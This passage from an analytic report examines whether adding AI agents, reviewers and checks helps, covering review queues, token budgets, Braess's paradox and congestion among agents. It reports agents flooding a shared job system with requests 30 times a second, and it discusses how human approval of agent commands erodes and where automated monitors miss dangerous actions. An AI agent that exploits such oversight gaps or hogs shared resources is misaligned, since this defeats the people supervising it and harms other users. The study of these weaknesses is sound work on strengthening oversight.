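| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled.

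The delays mainly affected work that people read closely. Before the rise in volume, the slowest tenth of pull requests with written human comments took at least 63 hours from first commit to completion. This figure peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. For all pull requests, the figure peaked at 66 hours and then fell because more of them bypassed human review. AI-authored changes took about 20% longer than others from the first human review to the merge. They didn't go through more rounds of review, although they did in the analysis that *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites.

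Merge rates and revert rates (how often a change is later undone) stayed roughly flat. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but not evidence that the skipped reviews would have found nothing. More lenient reviewing can keep the merge rate high, and reverts include only faulty changes that somebody noticed and chose to undo. He and colleagues acknowledge that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The company also had generous AI budgets and many new projects, so other companies may see different results.

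The study doesn't isolate the effect of adding AI reviewers either, because AI-written code, total volume and automated review all grew together. The number of pull requests with written human comments rose by about two-thirds, while the number without any human review rose to about nine times its earlier level (both calculated from the shares and the total growth).

Human review of public projects seems to have held up better. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 AI-related code repositories on GitHub. People other than the author continued to review about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests a few prolific contributors caused it.

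### People who click "approve"

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents outpacing the people who supervise them, and warns that it can begin long before any visible failure. One sign is approval fatigue, in which people who face many requests start approving them without reading them. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time.

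Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) measured how often 1,053 paid testers refused a dangerous command. They used Claude Code, a coding agent that can ask permission before each command. Partway through the session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

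Fatigue can explain only part of this, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early in a session. Testers who reached 50 prompts may also have clicked faster from the start. None of the testers was working on their own code, so they had little to lose by being careless. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing these prompts with an automated monitor that blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, ordinary users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which is consistent with habitual clicking, although most of those prompts are probably for safe commands.

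Some users turn off the approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about how agents handled files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent had automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated how asking for more approvals could make a system less safe. A guard scored the risk of 125 actions, 83 of them dangerous, and sent the riskier ones to a simulated person. In one version, the person caught every dangerous action in the first 25 requests, then became 2 percentage points less reliable with each further request, to a minimum of 20%. When the guard sent 64% of the actions for approval, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 57% when it sent all of them. The result follows from the assumed fatigue, so it shows only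 how the harm could arise. Anthropic's testers were also far less reliable when fresh than Turan's simulated person was.

Sending people fewer prompts doesn't guarantee that they read them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested a design in which people wrote permission rules in advance. They saw fewer prompts for actions that went too far, but approved a larger share of the ones they saw. Users had approved 133 of the 148 such actions that the agents carried out. People may also supervise agents by interrupting them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic usage data suggesting that experienced users let agents act without approval more often, but also interrupt them more often.

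Automated checks can take over some of the review load, but they can also miss dangerous actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which reading files and editing them within the project needs no check, which avoids delay on routine work. Most other actions go through a fast filter, and a slower second check examines only those it flags. The second check cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real actions, but raised misses from 6.6% to 17% on a small set of 52 dangerous ones.

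### When more reviewers shorten the queue

Supporters of more checking can reply that a team with a long review queue should simply add reviewers. This can work extremely well. If c equally fast reviewers share one queue, the average wait, as given in *SARC*, is

P / (c·μ − λ)

where P is the chance that an arriving item has to wait at all. At 9.5 arrivals an hour, a second reviewer lowers P from 95% to 31% and the average time in the system from 2 hours to less than 8 minutes. At 4 arrivals an hour, the second reviewer saves less than 4 minutes, because the first was seldom busy.

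These gains require each item to go to only one reviewer. If both must approve every patch, each still receives 9.5 patches an hour, and the patch waits for the slower verdict. The new reviewer must also add capacity. A team can easily start another copy of an AI reviewer, but the copy doesn't help if all its comments go to the same busy person or if it shares a rate limit with the other agents.

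In *DAG-Aware Request Scheduling for LLM Agent Workloads Under External Rate Limits*, Yalcinkaya, Henriksson and De ran 30 research pipelines under a shared rate limit. Each pipeline made 11 model calls, including calls from three reviewers working in parallel. In one setting, the limit was 20 calls a minute across all pipelines, so the 330 calls needed about 16 minutes. Adding three more reviewers to each pipeline would add 90 calls and four and a half minutes, even if the reviewers worked in parallel. Giving priority to the pipelines with the fewest unfinished calls cut the average completion time from 729 to 479 seconds, but this rule gave no benefit when the limit was looser and queues were short.

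A team that can't add review capacity can protect its reviewers by admitting less work. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes capping the total hours reviewers spend in each period and giving each submitter an allowance. The cap alone would leave reviewers time to read carefully but wouldn't prevent a backlog. If 110 hours of review work arrived each week under a 100-hour cap, the backlog would grow by 10 hours a week.

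The shop with 19 workers can do better by turning one of them into a second reviewer. If the new reviewer is as fast as the first, a patch takes about 2 hours 8 minutes from start to verdict instead of four hours. The remaining 18 workers send the two reviewers 9 patches an hour, only half a patch fewer than before.

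## The cost of coordinating more agents on a fixed budget

Turning a worker into a reviewer reduced the shop's output by half a patch an hour because a fixed staff has to divide its time. A fixed token budget also has to be divided, and adding agents uses up tokens in two further ways. Every agent has to read the background before it can do anything useful, and agents in a team have to write and read messages that a lone agent wouldn't need. Premise 2 is therefore false on a fixed budget, even if no agent waits in a queue.

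### Where the tokens go

Suppose the shop allows 120,000 tokens for building the discount codes. Each agent must first read 10,000 tokens of requirements and existing code, and each pair of agents spends 2,000 tokens on messages to each other. (These figures are made up for illustration.)

| Agents | Reading | Messages | Left for work | Left per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0 | 110,000 | 110,000 |
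| 2 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 98,000 | 49,000 |
| 4 | 40,000 | 12,000 | 68,000 | 17,000 |
| 6 | 60,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 5,000 |

Eight agents would need 136,000 tokens before any of them did any work. If seven of them exchanged messages only with the eighth, a coordinator, the team would have 26,000 tokens left, or 3,250 per agent.

Adding a reviewer here reduces the tokens left for the work by as much as adding any other agent. Two workers have 98,000 tokens for writing code. If a reviewer joins them, the three have 84,000 for both writing and reviewing.

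Whether quality suffers depends on how much the lost tokens would have improved the work. If a lone agent would finish the feature with 40,000 tokens and gain nothing from the rest, the shop has plenty left for a reviewer. But if one part of the job takes 60,000 tokens of connected reasoning, neither agent in a team of two has enough tokens to complete it.

Messages also lose information. A lone agent keeps what it has read in its context window, the text a model can consider at once, while in a team one agent reads the source and passes on a summary. The shop's planner might read that codes expire at midnight London time but tell the checkout worker only that they expire at midnight. The worker then uses the server's clock, and the codes expire at the wrong hour. In Blackwell's terms, the message is a noisy copy of what the planner read, so it is at best as useful as the original. This favours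 a lone agent only if everything fits into one context window and the model handles long texts well.

Real agents send fewer messages than the table assumes. In *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), coding teams sent 6.1 messages per run with two agents and 71.3 with eight, a 12-fold increase, while the number of pairs of agents grew 28-fold. Much of the increase in messages came from an opening round in which the agents contacted one another. Messages also got shorter as teams grew.

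Some coordination is worth the time it takes. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trained agents on rewards that the whole team shared. Coordination took 12.0% of working time when the team could have one specialist, 26.7% with up to four and 30.4% with up to eight. Teams of two to four did best when they spent 5–15% of their time coordinating, and teams of five to eight did best at 15–20%. Both did worse than average when they spent almost no time coordinating or more than 40%.

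### One agent against four kinds of team

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues compared 260 configurations of models, tasks and teams. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks and kept the prompts and tools the same. Besides a lone agent, they tested four kinds of team:

- **Independent agents** never communicate, and a final step strings their outputs together without comparing them or taking a vote.
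- **A central coordinator** hands out the work, checks what comes back and combines it.
- **Peers** debate in rounds until they agree.
- **A hybrid team** has a coordinator and also lets the other agents message each other.

The table gives the lone agent's average success, then each team's change relative to it.

| Task | Lone agent | Independent | Central coordinator | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
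| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% | Central, +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | 0% | Peers, +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% | Peers, +6% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −15% | −3% | Hybrid, −2% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% | Independent, +2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% | Hybrid, −39% |

The largest loss is greater than the largest gain in points, though smaller as a relative change. The coordinator's 81% gain on finance is a rise of 28 points, while the independent agents' 70% loss on planning is a fall of 40 points.

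In one trace from the planning benchmark, the task was to make a diorite wall, an item in Minecraft. A lone agent took three turns to look up the recipe, move six pieces of diorite onto the crafting grid and craft the wall. The centrally coordinated team assigned one agent to research the recipe, a second to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. The first two agents were redundant, because looking up a recipe takes a single step and every agent could already see the inventory. The team still used tokens to assign their jobs and report the results.

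Financial analysis suited a team because the agents could research different parts without waiting for each other's results, whereas each step in crafting depends on the last. A lone agent searched the news, company filings and other sources one at a time, and didn't cover enough of them. In the team, one agent covered regulation and news, one covered filings and one covered business operations, and the coordinator combined their findings.

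### How fixed was the budget?

Kim and colleagues report that coordination overhead ranged from 58% for independent agents to 515% for hybrid teams. Their formula measures extra reasoning turns, although they describe the overhead in one place as a count of messages. Independent agents send no messages, so their 58% comes from several agents together taking more turns than one.

| | Average success | Reasoning turns | Extra turns | Failed tasks relative to lone agent | "Error amplification" in traces |
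|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 58% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Peers | 47.7% | 26.1 | 263% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Central coordinator | 46.3% | 27.7 | 285% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 515% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

(The ratios of failed tasks are calculated from the average success rates.)

The token budgets may not have been equal. Kim and colleagues state that all systems had the same total of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per trial. Yet they also report 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for the lone agent and 21.5 for the central team, which succeeded almost equally often. Those figures imply that the team used about three times as many tokens. The study probably fixed the maximum number of reasoning rounds, and lone agents often stopped early. In that case, the teams did worse on planning despite using more tokens, and part of their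 gain on finance may come from the extra tokens.

### What "error amplification" measures

The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are estimates, based on the tokens in execution traces, of how much extra work arises when coordination failures compound. They cannot be how many times more wrong answers a team gives than a lone agent, because a lone agent fails on 53% of tasks and a team that failed on every task would fail only 1.9 times as often. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of failed tasks at about 1.1 to 1.3, and the average success rates imply an even lower ratio for every team except the independent agents.

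The contrast between 17.2 and 4.4 does favour central checking. The coordinator compared the agents' work before combining it, and errors in which an agent overlooked an established fact fell to 8.3%, from 15.8–25.2% for lone agents. Adding messages between the other agents undid some of this benefit. The rate of coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, was 12.4% in these hybrid teams, against 1.8% in teams with only a coordinator to connect the agents.

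Independent agents whose outputs nobody compares are a weak baseline for judging any checker, and a vote among them would have been a fairer test. The amplification figure also didn't help predict success once the analysis accounted for the other measurements. Central checking halved success on planning and reduced it by a fifth on command-line tasks, where independent agents did about as well as a lone one. The planning result is the stronger evidence, because each configuration attempted only 20 command-line tasks, giving its success rate a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way.

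### The 45% threshold

Teams tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time on its own. A strong agent leaves little for other agents to improve or for a reviewer to fix, but coordination still uses part of the budget.

The threshold comes from an equation that Kim and colleagues fitted to all 260 results. In it, the effect of more agents is proportional to

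0.040 − 0.236·P

where P is the lone agent's success, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect becomes negative when P exceeds 0.040/0.236 = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%.

The true threshold could be much lower or higher than the estimate, because the 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Kim and colleagues call the pattern their most robust finding because the term for the lone agent's success stayed significant in a stricter test, which allowed for the similarity of results from the same benchmark. But that term is positive and means only that teams do well on tasks where a lone agent does well. After the same test, they downgrade the term for diminishing returns, the 0.236, to a "directional pattern". Office tasks are also an exception to the pattern, because peers improved on a lone agent that already succeeded 62.9%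 of the time.

The full equation accounts for 37% of the variation in results it wasn't fitted to (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). A much simpler equation that uses only the model's ability and the numbers of tools and agents accounts for 36%. The full equation is better at ranking set-ups than at predicting their success rates. It picked the best of the five set-ups for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% by chance, but it predicted success poorly on a benchmark it hadn't been fitted to.

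### How large a team can get

Kim and colleagues estimate that the number of turns grows as the 1.7th power of team size, so doubling a team roughly triples its turns. They conclude that beyond three or four agents, a fixed budget leaves each agent too little to reason with. However, they found higher limits when they tested team size. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents and got worse with nine, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little from coordinated teams larger than five.

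Other studies also found that success rises and then falls as agents are added, though the peak varies. *MECoBench* (2026) gave one to five agents in simulated physical environments the same total number of steps, and medium-sized teams generally did best. Teams held up better than lone agents when a task involved many objects. In *AutoScientists* (2026), teams of agents ran scientific experiments, and the largest team was never the best. With 14 agents, every task scored below its best result. The paper lists duplicate proposals and rediscovered dead ends among the signs that a team is too large.

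In *CooperBench* (2026), where agents write code in a shared workspace, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline would be unsurprising if each agent has its own part and the result counts only when every part works. If the agents were equally capable and worked independently, a 68.6% success rate for two would imply about 57% for three and 47% for four. The measured rates were lower, which suggests that the agents also interfered with each other's work. Models that communicated more had fewer conflicting edits, but they didn't succeed more often.

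A larger team can finish more work while using its members less efficiently. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) doubled the number of agents to 20, and most models completed more tasks in total. But nearly all became slower to answer requests and hand in finished tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's efficiency score dropped from 99.8% to 73.2%, and o3-mini's from 95.4% to 46.8%.

### When a team is worth its tokens

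*Agensh* (2026) supports adding agents when a project is short of time and can easily buy more tokens, but it didn't test a fixed token budget. It gave teams running GPT-5.6 Sol six hours for each of five demanding software tasks. The share of tests passed rose from 19.3% with one agent to 20.7% with eight, 26.5% with 32 and 28.8% with 128. On one task, a team of 1,024 reached 55.1%, compared with 33.9% for a single agent. Larger teams also reached the same score sooner. However, teams of 128 had 128 times as many agent-hours as a single agent and passed only 1.5 times as many tests.

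Better tools can reduce coordination problems. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) attributes much of the performance loss in coding teams to agents editing separate copies of the project and discovering conflicts only when they merge. Its system rejects a conflicting edit as soon as an agent tries to save it, while the agent still has the context for it. With this system and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scores rose steadily as the maximum number of engineer agents increased from two to eight. The cost rose in proportion, so this result also supports spending more.

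On equal budgets, teams compare better against several separate attempts than against one long attempt. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) used a baseline called self-consistency, which samples one model several times and takes the most common answer. With the same amount of computing, debate was 1.3 points more accurate than this baseline, and a design in which agents combine earlier answers was 2.7 points more accurate. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), every agent had 12 hours, and one team of ten beat the best of ten independent agents on 8 of 12 tasks. The best of ten is a hard standard to beat because it assumes that someone can tell which result is best.

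Teams also don't always use more tokens than a lone agent. Fu and colleagues, whose study appears in the opening section, tested GPT-4.1 on GAIA, a set of research tasks that involve searching the web and reading files. Jarvis, a workflow that plans a task and passes the parts to executors, solved 46.7% of the tasks with 28% fewer tokens than a lone agent, which solved 37.6%. On the ten other benchmarks, Jarvis had been 7 points less accurate than the lone agent. EvoAgent, the only workflow that beat the lone agent on those ten, fell slightly behind it on GAIA while using 3.4 times as many tokens. Each GAIA result comes from a single run on 165 tasks, so the smaller differences are weak evidence. The reversal still shows that a team's record on one kind of task can be a poor guide to its value on another.

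Searching for security flaws should suit teams, because agents can look in different places without depending on each other. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided which were valid and new. With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned to its own section of code, found 21 using 6.5 million tokens.

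Anthropic judges the swarm and the independent agents comparable per token within the core code. The swarm appears to have found three times as many vulnerabilities per token overall, but about half of its finds were outside the core code, and the independent agents were restricted to that code. So the forum, the peer review and the arbiter helped the swarm find at least enough additional vulnerabilities to offset the tokens they used.

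Only 12 vulnerabilities appeared in both sets. Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary, but the swarm found far more that the independent agents missed than the reverse. The swarm missed 9 of the independent agents' 21 vulnerabilities, while they missed 254 of the swarm's 266, many of them in code they hadn't been told to search.

### Do better models remove the cost?

Newer models coordinate better in at least one respect. Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a browser-based fantasy game. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, larger swarms merged a far smaller share of their proposed code changes. The 80-agent swarms opened 876 changes with one model and 980 with the other, and left most of them unresolved. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, even in large swarms.

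They managed this largely by avoiding each other. The typical Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview agent worked almost entirely on files it had written itself. Of the five models, only Sonnet 5 both shared a fair amount of code and merged most of its changes. Appointing one agent chief executive, or assigning roles such as play tester, made little difference. Every swarm produced a bad game, so a high merge rate doesn't guarantee a good product.

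Similar agents also tend to duplicate work. In an early version of the experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their first line of development the same name. More capable copies of one model would still start from the same instructions and could easily make the same choice.

As models improve, a team also has to beat a stronger lone agent. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) compared teams with lone agents on customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Across 13 combinations of model and company, teams scored an average of 30.5 points lower. About three-quarters of the loss came from cases in which the team used up its allowance before finishing. In both the OpenAI and Google pairs, the larger model lost more on average. GPT-5 nano lost 11 points and GPT-5 mini 19, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite lost 25 and Gemini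 3 Flash 54 (all calculated from the published results). Gemini 3 Flash lost 81 points on the telephone tasks, so the lone agent must have solved at least 81% of them. But size alone doesn't determine the loss, since the small Qwen3.5-4B lost 71 points on the same tasks and must also have done well alone. None of these is among the strongest current models, but large losses where a lone agent does well are what we would expect from the 45% threshold.

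With stronger models, the agents' jobs seem to matter more than their number. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), a GPT-5.6 Sol agent led 2 to 16 workers that ran a cheaper model, Luna. The agents had to work out the behaviour of a program whose code they couldn't see. Two workers helping with planning raised the score by 3.2% over a lone agent, and sixteen raised it by 7.1%, because each brought back more information about the program. Going from two to four workers that wrote or verified code also raised the score, but going from four to sixteen lowered it slightly. The extra verifiers checked work that the lead could already coordinate and added no new information about the program.

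## Braess's paradox and agents that choose their own route

In the last example, a lead agent decided what its workers did, but agents often choose for themselves which tool to call, which copy of a model to use or which reviewer to ask. When many agents share these services, each choice affects how long the others wait. A new option can change which services the agents choose, which makes premise 3 false. Sometimes every agent ends up slower than before, even though each makes the best choice for itself.

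### A free road that costs everyone 15 minutes

The mathematician Dietrich Braess described the problem in 1968. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel to work each morning by one of two routes:

- The northern route starts with a narrow road to A, which takes one minute for every 100 drivers on it. A wide road from A to work then always takes 45 minutes.
- The southern route starts with a wide road to B, which always takes 45 minutes. A narrow road from B to work then takes one minute for every 100 drivers on it.

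If 2,000 drivers take each route, every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. A driver who switched routes would gain nothing, because the extra car would make the other narrow road slightly slower.

Now the city opens a one-way link from A to B that takes no time. The first driver to use it takes both narrow roads and needs only about 40 minutes. A narrow road takes 40 minutes even with all 4,000 drivers on it, which is still less than 45, so the narrow roads are the best choice whatever the other drivers do. Everyone takes both, and every trip takes 80 minutes.

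A driver who went back to the northern route alone would need 40 + 45 = 85 minutes. The drivers are therefore in a Nash equilibrium, which Motter and Timme (2018) describe in *Antagonistic Phenomena in Network Dynamics* as a stable state in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. If all the drivers agreed to avoid the link, each trip would again take 65 minutes, but any one driver could save 25 minutes by breaking the agreement. Closing the link removes that option and shortens everyone's trip by 15 minutes.

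The "you can always ignore it" argument holds for one driver as long as the others drive as before. Once they change their routes, a driver who ignores the link takes five minutes longer than one who uses it. In Graham's scheduling anomalies, a fixed rule caused the delay, and a better order of jobs removed it. In Braess's paradox, each driver already chooses the best route available, so better judgement by individual drivers would not help.

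### When a new option can and cannot hurt

The effect of the link depends on the amount of traffic (all times calculated from the example).

| Drivers | Minutes per trip without the link | Minutes per trip with the link |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 55 | 40 |
| 3,000 | 60 | 60 |
| 4,000 | 65 | 80 |
| 6,000 | 75 | 90 |
| 9,000 | 90 | 90 |

The link helps when there are fewer than 3,000 drivers and hurts when there are between 3,000 and 9,000. Above 9,000, the narrow roads are so slow that nobody uses the link. A trial with light traffic could therefore make the link look like a success.

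The paradox occurs only when travellers choose routes by their own travel time and roads slow down as they fill. In this example, it also requires a link that lets people take both of two crowded roads, where before they had to choose one. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026) calls the paradox "neither rare nor anomalous" and cites reports of it from New York, Boston and Seoul.

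Legrand and Touati (2007), in *Non-Cooperative Scheduling of Multiple Bag-of-Task Applications*, give a more general condition. The paradox can occur only if the new equilibrium is Pareto-inefficient, meaning that some other arrangement would be better for everyone. Every arrangement that was possible before the addition is still possible after it, so if everyone was better off before, the old arrangement would be better for everyone.

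The paradox cannot occur if each job makes a single choice among separate servers that slow down as their load grows. At equilibrium, every server in use takes the same time, because otherwise some jobs would switch. If adding a server raised that time, each server already in use would be slower than before and so would be carrying more jobs. That is impossible because the total number of jobs hasn't changed.

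Legrand and Touati prove a similar result for a harder case. Several schedulers each send as many tasks as they can to the same machines, and each machine divides its network connection and processor equally among the schedulers. In this case, adding a machine, bandwidth or processing power can never slow all the schedulers at once.

Adding bandwidth can still lower average throughput. In one of their examples, four applications share a machine, and raising the bandwidth from 7.7 to 10.2 units cuts average throughput by 8%, with two applications speeding up and two slowing down (the 8% and the split are calculated from their figures). This is not Braess's paradox, because some users gain, but it would be just as unwelcome to a company that owned all four applications.

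### From roads to queues and networks

Waiting times in a pipeline usually come from queues. Tao, Baxter and Weaver (2001) note in *A Multi-Agent, Policy-Gradient approach to Network Routing* that Cohen and Kelly constructed a queueing version of the paradox in 1990. The online shop can illustrate the idea with made-up figures.

Suppose the shop's workers finish 12 patches an hour, and each patch needs a test and then a review. Workers can choose between two routes. One uses the shared test server and then a slow reviewer that always takes 20 minutes. The other uses a private test environment that always takes 20 minutes and then the shared fast reviewer. The test server and the fast reviewer can each handle 15 patches an hour. If each receives 6 an hour, the simple queueing formula gives the time a patch spends there as 1/(15 − 6) hours, or 6 minutes 40 seconds, so each patch takes 26 minutes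 40 seconds in all.

Now someone adds a converter that lets patches go from the shared test server to the fast reviewer. Conversion always takes 10 minutes. The first patch to go this way needs only 23 minutes 20 seconds, so other workers start using the converter too. The queues grow until all three routes take 30 minutes. By then, half the patches use the converter and each shared service receives 9 patches an hour. Every patch takes 3 minutes 20 seconds longer than before the converter was added.

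The shop is only an analogy, and no one seems to have tested whether a new tool, model endpoint (an address to which agents send requests for a model) or reviewer causes the paradox among agents doing real work. For the paradox to arise, agents would have to choose routes by speed and know roughly how long the waits are. Agents that always call the first tool named in their prompts may never reach the equilibrium. If the pipeline's rules assign each patch a route, the agents have no choice and the paradox cannot arise. A new reviewer that is only one more option in a single choice cannot cause it either, by the argument about separate servers.

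*Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2002) simulates computer networks in which an agent at each router (a device that forwards data) sends packets along the path with the lowest cost for those packets. In one worked example with six travellers, a new link raises each traveller's cost from 83 units to 92. The same link would lower a lone traveller's cost from 61 to 31, so it again helps when traffic is light. In the simulations, the cost per packet was up to 32% higher with these self-interested routers than with agents whose goals better matched the performance of the whole network.

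### Language models on Braess's network

In the most direct test with language models, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025, *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*) had 18 GPT-4o agents choose routes for 40 rounds, as in the original problem, with or without a "bridge" between the two routes. Without the bridge, each agent loses 300 units if the agents split evenly between the routes. With the bridge, the only equilibrium is for all 18 to use it, and each loses 360.

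The number of agents that used the bridge depended on how the prompt described earlier rounds. It averaged 4.7 when agents saw a full transcript with their own payoffs and everyone's choices. It averaged 17.7 when they saw a short summary of their own choices and their regret (how much better they would have done on the best route). In an earlier experiment with the same costs, an average of 14.8 out of 18 people used the bridge each round. Summaries helped agents choose well for themselves but generally left the group worse off than full transcripts did.

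Closing the bridge would not always have saved the full 60 units. Without it, agents with full transcripts tended to crowd onto the same route, leaving about 15% on the other. Their average cost was therefore 340 or more (calculated from the shares), not far below 360. Agents with summaries split more evenly. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may behave differently on the same network.

### Crowding without an added route

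Other experiments show agents overloading or wasting shared resources, but for different reasons. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven agents repeatedly decided whether to use a shared resource, such as a radio channel. The resource was overloaded if more agents tried to use it than it had room for. Each agent ran a small, old language model that forecast demand, and ordinary code turned the forecast into a decision. In the more sophisticated versions, the agents used different models and adapted to past results. In the most advanced version, they also formed groups.

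With room for only one agent, the most advanced agents overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds. Agents that each tried at random one time in seven would overload it in about 26% (calculated from the probabilities). The adaptive agents tended to form two groups of three whose members acted alike, and three agents cannot fit into one place. With room for five, the advanced agents almost never overloaded the resource, while random agents trying five times in seven would do so in 36% of rounds. The advanced agents began to do better than random ones when there was room for about half the agents.

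This is ordinary congestion, because Johnson compared different agents at each level of capacity and added no new option that drew agents into a worse equilibrium. The comparison also favours the random agents, because Johnson set their rate of trying using the capacity and the number of agents, and the other agents knew neither. Johnson advises a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations to use identical, cheap software in the cars, but that software would need the right rate of trying built in. Johnson also reports that larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, did worse in the same game.

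Anthropic saw a more extreme case of congestion when it asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that requested access 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million job requests, or about one in 20,000. Again, no new route caused the congestion. Anthropic doesn't report how many jobs the system could have accepted if the agents had sent requests less often, so the figures don't show how much work the congestion prevented.

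Agents can also leave a resource idle. In Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, agents sent jobs to two servers, A and B. Server A had recovered from a failure, but a delayed status report still listed it as unavailable. In the main test, nine agents had one last chance to finish their jobs. Server A could take six jobs and B could take two. All nine agents saw a record showing that A had just completed a job.

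Four of the five models sent all or nearly all their valid requests to A. They completed about six jobs and left B idle, although the two servers could have completed eight. The fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, sent most of its requests to B, the smaller server, and completed 4.9 jobs. If each agent independently chose A with a probability of 74%, the best fixed value, they would complete an average of 7.4 jobs.

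When all nine agents choose A, each has a six in nine chance of success, but an agent that alone switched to B would be certain to succeed. All nine choosing A is therefore not an equilibrium, and the loss comes from poor coordination, not Braess's paradox. The agents all received the same prompt and couldn't see each other's choices, so they tended to make the same choice. Telling them that nine agents were competing did not prevent this, and Claude Haiku 5.5 still chose A every time.

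The recovered server was still useful, and for GPT-6.1 Sol, sharing the record raised completed jobs from 2.1 to 6.0. But when A could take only three jobs, sharing this good news lowered GPT-6 Luna's completed jobs from 4.7 to 3.8, because more agents crowded onto A. Crowding did not reduce completed jobs when only six jobs remained or when the agents had a second chance to submit them.

### Allocation, prices and quotas

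Closing the link is nearly the best solution for the 4,000 drivers as a group. A planner who could assign every route would send 500 drivers across it. Their trips would take 45 minutes and everyone else's would take 67.5, for an average of 64.7 minutes, compared with 65 if the link were closed. A daily quota of 500 passes would give the same result, as would a charge that drivers disliked as much as 22.5 minutes of delay. But unless drivers took turns using the link or the others were compensated, 3,500 drivers would be 2.5 minutes worse off than if it were closed.

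A company that owns all the agents can charge tolls without using money, by subtracting a penalty from an agent's score when it uses a crowded service. This works only if the agent considers its score when choosing. Wolpert and Tumer treat such tolls as one way of changing agents' goals, and in their simulations, routers with better-matched goals almost always avoided the paradox. Tao and colleagues rewarded every router for short trips across the whole network, and the routers learned to avoid choices that helped their own packets but harmed the group. Neither result shows that a language model would respond to a penalty described in its prompt.

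When agents make the same choice because they share a prompt, giving them different information can help. Ezaki and colleagues showed each agent a random number without saying what it was for. Sol's completed jobs rose from 6.0 to 7.4 and Gemini's from 4.9 to 7.4, but Haiku and Luna still sent nearly everything to A. In a further test, the numbers helped only if they differed within a group. Sol completed 7.3 jobs with different numbers and 5.1 when all nine agents had the same number, although it chose A about equally often in both cases.

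Explicit rules worked better for Haiku. When a rule sent agents with numbers below 0.22 to B and the rest to A, Haiku and Sol followed it exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average. They fell short of eight because the number of agents below the cut-off varied by chance. A rule that let the other agents choose lowered Luna's result from 6.3 to 5.3, because too many of them also went to B.

To prevent the flood of requests that Anthropic describes, the system should limit how often each agent may ask. Anthropic instead suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on rules, but cautions that the forum's success would depend on the agents' instructions, motives and willingness to cooperate. A limit enforced by the queue would not need their agreement.

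A central allocator could avoid both kinds of failure, because it can leave a harmful option unused and count how many jobs it has sent to each server. Wolpert and Tumer warn that central managers can be brittle and hard to scale, and a slow one would become another queue. Ezaki and colleagues propose comparing a coordinating AI with a simple scheduler that uses the same information, but they haven't run the test. For nine jobs and two servers of known capacity, a short ordinary program could fill all eight places.

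## How checkers come to rely on one another

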